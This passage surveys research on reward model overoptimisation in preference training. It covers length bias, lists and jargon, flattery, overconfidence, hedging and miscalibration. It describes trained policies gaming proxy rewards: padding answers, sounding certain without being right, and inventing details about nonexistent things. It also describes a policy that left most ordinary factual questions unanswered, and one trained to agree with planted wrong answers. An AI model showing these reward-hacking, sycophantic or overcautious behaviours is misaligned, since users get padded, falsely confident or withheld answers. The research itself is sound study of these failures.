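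The two sets of experiments are compatible. Coste and colleagues added errors at random, and ensembles handle random errors best. If real raters share a liking for long lists, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all give long lists higher scores.

### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model, so that it learns about the unfamiliar answers that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the result but did not test it. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. At the peak of the reinforcement learning example above, the predicted score is 1.79 with one round, 3.04 with two, 3.76 with three and 4.28 with four, so each round adds less than the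 one before.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Retraining the reward model helped, and the gains flattened after about three rounds, broadly as predicted. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at such distances, though a little over-optimisation remained in every setup they tested. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was no better than using the latest one.

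The prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, but policies trained this way over-optimised in the second round and never got their average gold score above zero again. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy in prolonged training. Policies that restarted each round from the supervised model, with the same way of sampling preference data, improved in every round. A better reward model may therefore be unable to repair a policy that has stopped producing varied answers, since reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy still produces. The models were very small by current standards, so the severity of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

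### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one and tested it in new experiments. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K, guided by M comparisons, can then gain at most

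σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain because a policy that stays near its starting point cannot be very selective. The second limits it because the data say nothing about answers that appear in no comparison. Once K passes the second term, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the second limit by 37%.

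Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score each proxy could reach through best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M), where M is the number of training pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Reweighting the sampled answers according to the closed-form optimum of the penalised objective gave similar results.

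The evidence for diminishing returns to data is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better once the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better when there was no noise. The formula gives only an upper bound on the gain, so it doesn't predict how far quality falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues neither trained a policy nor used human labels, so their results don't show whether the rule holds for the reinforcement learning that developers run.

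### When the most accurate proxy is not the best one to train on

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well. They found weak evidence for this, but later work gives reasons to doubt it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models to judge which of two short stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others gave only a verdict. Proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from the verdicts of a gold judge with 32 billion. The proxies then supplied preferences for online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs for the judge to compare.

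At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained with verdict-only judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. Evidently, a judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may be less accurate on the answers that a policy moves towards. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the result does not show that reasoning itself was at fault. Larger verdict-only judges produced better policies even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, in line with the 2022 finding on proxy size.

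### From a hump to a plateau

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the rise in proxy reward reflects real improvement. If the proxy score rises by two standard deviations and the gold score by one, half of the proxy gain is unsupported. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and averaged the scores of two gold models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was unsupported, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. In one run, the unsupported share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, because the gold score stopped rising around step 370 while the proxy score kept rising.

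In these runs, the gold score levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. A developer waiting for a visible decline could therefore keep training long after the benefits had ended. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the lack of a larger fall to the KL penalty. Their direct evidence is weak, because an exploratory run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range of their main runs. But the explanation is consistent with the 2022 finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a policy stopped near its peak cannot decline. It is also consistent with the results of Coste and colleagues, who found that a strong enough penalty prevented over-optimisation of single proxies.

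### What a gold score leaves out

A gold model is itself a trained model and makes errors. In the riddle example, it scored the answer about potholes above "A sponge". These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, miss any difference between the gold model and what people want. If human raters favour confident answers, a gold model trained on their choices will tend to score such answers higher, and so will a proxy trained on the gold model's labels. A policy that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate could then raise both scores, and the experiment would record an improvement. The curves may therefore understate over-optimisation in real systems.

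Using additional judges helps only if they make different errors. The two gold models in the study by Wang, Du and colleagues agreed on 91% of test pairs, but both belong to the same series of reward models. Judges from an unrelated family agreed with their combined score on 85% to 86%. The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues matched Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but this is weak evidence of its reliability on stories from a heavily optimised policy. Their recheck of some results with another judge was inconclusive.

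A single score also cannot show which symptom is responsible when quality stalls. Wang, Du and colleagues compared two proxies that were trained on the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs. Policies trained against the first proxy invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about studies, towns and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the second did so for 17% to 30% of these questions, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. The gold score levelled off in both cases. Few evaluation prompts concerned things that do not exist, so distinguishing the two failures required separate sets of probe questions.

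## Experiments on length and other surface features

Length is the easiest symptom to isolate because researchers can count tokens exactly, compare answers of equal length, and reward a policy only for length. Such experiments can separate the effect of a surface feature from the effect of better content, which a single gold score cannot do.

### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues ran standard RLHF with PPO on Llama-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human-labelled examples of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a language model wrote one reply after being told to be helpful and another after being told to be unhelpful.

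| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the fine-tuned model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the fine-tuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The third row comes from sorting answers into groups by length and comparing rewards within each group. Singhal and colleagues used groups 20 tokens wide and weighted each group by the number of answers in it. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes 90 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 10 long ones with an average of 1.0, so the overall average is 0.1. After PPO, the policy writes 10 short answers that average 0.1 and 90 long ones that average 1.1, so the overall average is 1.0. The total gain is 0.9, but the average within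 each group rose by only 0.1, so 11% of the gain remains when answers of similar length are compared. The other 0.8 arises because the policy writes 80 more long answers, and long answers already averaged 1 point more than short ones.

On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after PPO fell into the same groups, so those percentages are based on a small part of the data. Runs with three times the KL weight changed length less, which allowed a fairer comparison. In those runs, the percentages were 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, and the overall pattern was the same. Stack may differ because the fine-tuned model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

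The calculation does not reveal whether the longer answers deserved their higher rewards. Singhal and colleagues approached that question by replacing the learned reward with a formula that depends on length alone:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

On WebGPT, the length-based reward had a target L of 156 tokens. An answer of 156 tokens scored 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. Policies trained on this reward beat the fine-tuned model almost exactly as often as policies trained on the learned reward did.

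The judges were language models standing in for human raters, and any bias they had towards long answers cannot explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length-only policy averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Removing the penalty had a larger effect on RLCD, where it raised the average from 98 tokens to 163 and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, which is improbable under the reference model, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Stack was the only dataset on which picking the longest of eight answers did nearly as well as training.

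A length-only reward can therefore improve answers somewhat. The experiment casts more doubt on the learned reward models, which required thousands of human or synthetic judgements and showed no clear advantage over counting tokens.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the PPO stage: tripling the KL weight, rescaling the rewards, subtracting a penalty for length, and discarding answers above a length limit. Every run that raised the reward still produced longer answers than the fine-tuned model and ended with a lower reward than standard PPO. The length penalty kept the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack. Discarding long answers did the same on Stack and RLCD.

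Some of the extra length was evidently unnecessary. On WebGPT, three of the changes cut the average output length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, and the resulting policies still won 45% to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. Win rates on RLCD were lower, at 41% to 44%.

Changes to the reward model had larger but less consistent effects. One change balanced the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

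Another change added artificial pairs in which an answer to the question asked is preferred to an answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, and the policy matched standard PPO using only 139 tokens. But on RLCD, the same change produced longer answers than standard PPO and a win rate of 44%. No intervention worked on all three datasets.

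### From a small skew to a strong one

The preference data had only a mild bias towards length. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlations between score and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

Reward models favour longer answers partly because length is easier to learn than the subtler reasons behind most raters' choices. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs where the model scored it much higher than the rejected answer, and usually the shorter one where the model scored it much lower.

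Optimisation then amplifies whatever the reward model has learned. Suppose a reward model had learned only WebGPT's 55.7% majority for longer answers, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. With the KL weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the policy would choose the longer of two answers 99.7% of the time if both were equally probable before optimisation. Tripling the weight to 0.12 would lower this only to 87%, which helps explain why a stronger penalty did not stop answers from growing.

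DPO also magnifies a small skew towards longer answers in its training data. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two human-labelled datasets. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarisation data. The DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller beta made them even longer.

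The reward implied by a DPO policy, β log(π/π_ref), had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, so the lengthening did not come from a strong preference for length in that data. On answers that the policy itself generated, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implied reward. Park and colleagues compare this to the way an ordinary reward model fails on answers unlike its training data. A developer who checked only the preference data would have missed the length bias.

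Their remedy adds one term, α(length of chosen − length of rejected), inside DPO's loss. With an α of 0.01, a chosen answer that is 20 tokens longer than its rival raises the predicted margin by 0.2 before the policy has learned anything. Length therefore accounts for part of the preference, and the pair has less influence on training. At the start of training, a pair whose chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter has about 22% more influence than one whose chosen answer is 20 tokens longer. At a given beta, the term made answers much shorter with no statistically significant change in win rate. Win rate improved by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries compared with ordinary DPO runs that reached the same length through a larger beta.

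On dialogue, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its GPT-4-judged win rate peaked there, and afterwards only length and KL divergence kept growing. The run with the length term improved throughout two passes and finished with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards length and then fails to learn anything harder. Length probably only partly explains why DPO runs peak early, since the hump that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found remained after a correction for length.

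### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Length is hard to study alone in ordinary data because long answers also tend to have more lists, more technical words and more general claims. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one such feature. For list structure, a sentence about the benefits of exercise became a numbered list of the same benefits. For vagueness, a form of hedging, a specific account of how exercise reduces fat became a string of broad claims about health. GPT-4o first rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both answers in a pair were rewrites, any general effect of rewriting applied to both.

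Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority verdicts with the rankings of four open reward models. The two differed on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% for list structure. The models ranked the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, and people tended to prefer it too. They ranked the verbose answer higher only 60.1% of the time.

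Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's strength and the verdict was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The opposite signs mean that the models tended to reward what people slightly disliked. This matters more than the threefold difference in size that Bharadwaj and colleagues emphasise.

The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did but disagreed with them on roughly 40% of individual pairs, so similar overall rates do not mean that the models and people made the same choices. Commercial language models acting as judges, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a clearer bias towards flattery. They chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

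The training data account for some of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Raters may not have liked the jargon itself, since the answers that contained it may have been better in other ways. People who saw jargon in isolation favoured it less, which fits this reading, but jargon may also attract more criticism when it stands out than it would in an ordinary answer.

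Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated version of a feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did. They checked overall quality with a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, so the results do not show how a trained policy's answers would change.

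### Reward models that overcorrect

Developers of newer reward models have curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model unaffected by verbosity should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is verbose.

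| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, did not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it gave high scores to long ones. The four newer models gave correct solutions lower scores when they were verbose, and often ranked them below shorter wrong ones. The accuracy of the Allen Institute's model fell by 25 percentage points as a result. A small language model wrote the verbose versions, so some of the lower scores may reflect clutter or new mistakes in the rewrites.

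The penalty does not apply to every kind of answer. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still correlated positively with length (0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). A reward model can thus favour length in general but penalise it in worked solutions, a difference that a single correlation over all prompts would hide.

Fein and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. They found a direction associated with verbosity by subtracting a reward model's average internal state for concise solutions from its average for verbose ones, then removed that direction before the final layer computed the score. The Allen Institute's model then picked the verbose correct solution 75.5% of the time instead of 56.2%, with no loss on concise ones. In a separate test with 64 candidate answers per prompt, the average size of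 the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five models. The uncorrected 0.10 is already far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023. The comparison is rough because the prompts and candidate answers differ, but it suggests that reward models have become much less dependent on length.

Other stylistic preferences are harder to name and remove. To estimate how closely an answer resembled a language model's style, Fein and colleagues compared its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. Each reward model's scores correlated with this measure at 0.2 to 0.4, positively or negatively, for some language models, although the average was only about 0.1. A policy trained on such a reward could drift towards the style of a particular model family without any change in length or layout. Fein and colleagues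 also warn that correcting for one feature may redirect a bias instead of removing it, because the features correlate with one another. A length penalty, for example, might lead the policy to raise its score through confident wording instead.

### Whether length is a fault

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) address overcorrection in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, arguing that how much length should influence the reward depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a sentence. On this view, a reward model that ignores length loses information about what people want.

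The main evidence comes from WebGPT. An ordinary reward model made errors on 19.5% of the pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer. Length balancing, which Singhal and colleagues tried, raised the error rate on those pairs to 44.3% and lowered it from 64.2% to 37.2% on pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer.

These numbers are weaker support than they appear, because Bu and colleagues define the first group, which they call "length-sensitive", by which answer won rather than by what the prompt asked for. A rule that always picks the longer answer would make no errors in that group and be wrong every time in the other. Reducing length bias will therefore tend to raise errors in the first group and lower them in the second, whether or not length had any legitimate value.

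Overall accuracy is a better test, and balancing did some harm, lowering it from 62.2% to 59.1%. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, offer another reading of such losses. In their data, the longer answer won 58% of the time, so a reward model could reach that accuracy by always choosing the longer answer, without understanding the text. When a model stops relying on length, its accuracy falls even if longer answers are no better. Held-out labels cannot show whether the model's judgement has worsened, because they come from the same kind of raters and reflect any bias those raters had.

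Trained policies provide more independent evidence. Bu and colleagues built an adaptive reward model that scores quality and length separately and weights length according to the prompt. They had GPT-4o compare two policies, one trained on this model and one on a length-balanced reward model, with a policy trained on the ordinary reward model, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. The length-balanced policy averaged 125 tokens, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45%. The adaptive policy averaged 228 tokens, winning 37% and losing 28%. If GPT-4o had merely favoured length, the ordinary policy would have beaten both. More likely, some of the ordinary policy's length was padding, and balancing removed useful content along with it. However, the adaptive method is not a general solution, because with two other base models its reward model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

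Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, take the opposing position and treat length as a spurious factor. Their ideal reward would stay the same if only an answer's length changed. They argue that more data will not fix the bias, because a larger sample of raters who favour long answers would have the same preference. This ideal still allows a higher reward for an answer that is longer because it covers more. Their training method is stricter, because it sorts answers into bins by length and penalises any difference in the distribution of rewards between bins. If longer answers are better on average, this removes some of the reward they deserve.

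Much of the dispute about length depends on what researchers hold fixed. Few would defend rewarding the longer of two answers that contain the same information. If the longer answer contains more information, its reward should depend on whether the user needed it. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers meant to separate the quality of the content from its verbosity.

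Length bias is harder to correct because reward does not rise steadily with length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to the relation between length and reward. The reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A constant penalty per token cannot match this curve. If the bias adds 1 point of reward by 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.005 points per token removes only half the bias at 100 tokens, all of it at 200, and 1 point too much at 400.

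### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

These experiments explain why preference training can lengthen answers, but they do not show whether deployed assistants became wordier during 2025 and 2026. Total output is a poor measure of this because many recent models write long reasoning before the answer the user sees. A model's output could grow from 400 tokens to 2,000 while its visible answer shrinks from 400 to 300, with reasoning making up the other 1,700. Reasoning and visible answers may also grow for different reasons. Developers train much of the reasoning on problems with checkable answers, where extra steps can help a model reach the right result, so longer reasoning is not evidence that raters like long answers.

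Figures on the cost of testing models mostly reflect the reasoning the models produce. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article that covers models released up to early 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 to test 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 to test more than 80 others, or about $430 per reasoning model and at most $30 for each of the rest. The article attributes the higher cost to the larger number of tokens that reasoning models produce, but developers also charge more per token for their latest models, so the ratio of costs overstates the ratio of lengths.

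Measuring visible wordiness requires a standard for how long an answer needs to be. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of prompts that a short reply can fully satisfy. Each prompt comes with the shortest answer that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient, and the main score is based on how far a model's answer exceeds that length. If nine words are enough and a model writes sixty, the excess is 51 words. The benchmark avoids the dispute over whether extra length is informative by using only questions where extra length adds no information. The score therefore cannot apply to open-ended requests, where the dispute matters most.

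Researchers could test whether a model's answers are getting longer by running the same prompts on successive versions and counting only the visible text, but few such measurements appear to have been published. The trend is hard to predict from the experiments because older reward models favoured long answers and some newer ones penalise them.

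## Experiments on confidence and hedging

Critics say that preference-trained models hedge too much and also that they sound too sure. The same answer can do both. The over-trained answer about the tomato plant said "definitely", then ended with a general caution that did not qualify that claim. Experiments on reward models are consistent with this. Most reward models penalise doubt about a particular claim, but some reward vague wording that avoids any definite claim.

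### Three signals that can disagree

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability a model computes for its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model diagnosing a sick plant might compute a probability of 95% for "overwatering", state 80% confidence if asked, and otherwise write "it may be overwatered". If such diagnoses are right 80% of the time, the stated confidence is calibrated, but the computed probability, which users of a chat assistant normally don't see, is 15 points too high. The hedge has no number attached, so judging its calibration requires an assumption about what "may" means.

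Calibration error should also be reported with a measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model that has 75% confidence in every answer and gets 75% of them right has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

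### Computed probabilities before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training (everything that follows pretraining), but matched it much less closely afterwards. Developers have seldom published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

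Outside researchers can make the comparison when a developer releases both versions of a model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) does so for six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
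| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated after post-training. Their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 16 points on average, and 13 of those points remained when the researchers prompted the post-trained models without the usual chat format. But post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and often training on checkable answers, so the table cannot show how much of this increase came from preference training.

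In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that then went through DPO. They drew 50 answers to each question and used another language model to group answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were less so.

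Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between base and reward-trained models to the training loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from its leading answers would lower its prediction loss, so pretraining tends to remove the error if the model can easily learn the correction. Training for reward does not push the model to make this correction. This explains why calibration can be lost, but as they acknowledge, a reward-trained model could still happen to be well calibrated.

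### Calibration error can fall for the wrong reason

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three training methods on the same data. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further with each method on seven question-answering tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
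| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's summary says that both methods made the model's confidence less reliable. As the body of the paper explains, ECE fell because accuracy rose. If a model has 95% confidence in every answer and its accuracy improves from 75% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.15, but its confidence is no more informative than before.

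Each DPO pair in this experiment consists of a right answer and a wrong one, so the result is evidence about the DPO algorithm, not about how raters' preferences affect confidence.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and earned up to half a point more for using words that expressed certainty. After 750 steps, its expected calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103. Neither this rise (p = 0.38) nor the difference from a control model with ordinary fine-tuning (p = 0.41) was statistically significant. The "collapse" in the title refers to what Sahoo thinks would happen if the trend continued.

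The null result has limited scope too. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suspects that this resistance weakened the effect. The reward also acted on the model's words, while the test measured the probabilities of the options A to D. The model's writing could have become much more emphatic without those probabilities changing.

### The confidence that models state

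Reward models directly favour high stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench and appended a confidence score to each answer. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. The copies were otherwise identical, so answer quality cannot explain the preference.

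The evidence on whether this bias makes a trained policy overconfident is less consistent. Leng and colleagues compared released models before and after PPO or DPO, and found that the later versions mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while the earlier ones used a wider range. They then trained their own models and report that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. Their detailed results for Llama3-8B contradict this, since expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests. For Mistral-7B, the changes were small and went in both directions.

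Rising accuracy again explains much of this. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, PPO raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 55% to 74% and cut its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was already about 98% before PPO, which left almost no room for it to rise, and over 99% afterwards.

A further run provides better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. In ordinary PPO the prompts did not ask for confidence, so the reward model seldom rated responses that contained a confidence score. Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Compared with ordinary PPO, this raised ECE in 9 of the 12 Llama3-8B tests. On commonsense questions with written reasoning, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.27. In several tests AUROC fell to almost exactly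 0.5, as it would if the model stated nearly the same confidence every time.

### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format adds another source of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when models stated a percentage, and 27 when models chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

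The researchers presented all four options of each question in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them. This design makes the effect easy to interpret, because the content is the same in both versions. It also means the size of the calibration errors doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where a model mostly assesses answers it picked. The effect varied a good deal between models. With stated percentages, it was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 35 for Qwen3 30B.

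The experiment does not show that preference training causes the effect, because supervised fine-tuning on conversations could also teach a model that the assistant's replies are usually right.

### Doubt in words

People rarely ask an assistant for a percentage, so the wording an assistant uses unprompted matters more to them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 MMLU questions to nine 2023 models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. They counted "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain it's", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, but maybe it's". About 5% of answers contained either kind of phrase when the prompt was plain, compared with about 65% when the prompt asked the model to indicate its certainty.

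Across all prompts except the plain one, an average of 20% of answers contained strengtheners (expressions of certainty) and 14% contained weakeners (expressions of doubt). Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Confident answers were therefore more likely to be right, but still wrong far too often to justify their tone.

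Zhou and colleagues traced the pattern to RLHF, the last stage of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned version used more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

Across several public preference datasets, strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), as were weakeners (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers somewhat more often than answers with strengtheners, and answers with weakeners least often. Raters thus disfavoured expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty. A policy trained on their choices should learn to make assertions without either kind of marker,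 which fits the small number of markers that models used unprompted.

The skew against weakeners is small, but optimisation can amplify it. If the two percentages are treated as odds of about 47 to 53, the formula for the optimal policy turns them into about 24 to 76 at a beta of 0.1. However, the comparisons were uncontrolled. Writers who hedge may know less, so raters may have rejected some of these answers for being worse rather than for hedging.

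A controlled test of newer reward models removes that doubt for the reward models, but not for the raters. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged. A sensible reward model would rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong ones. Every model they tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, even though these models had mostly stopped favouring longer answers. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

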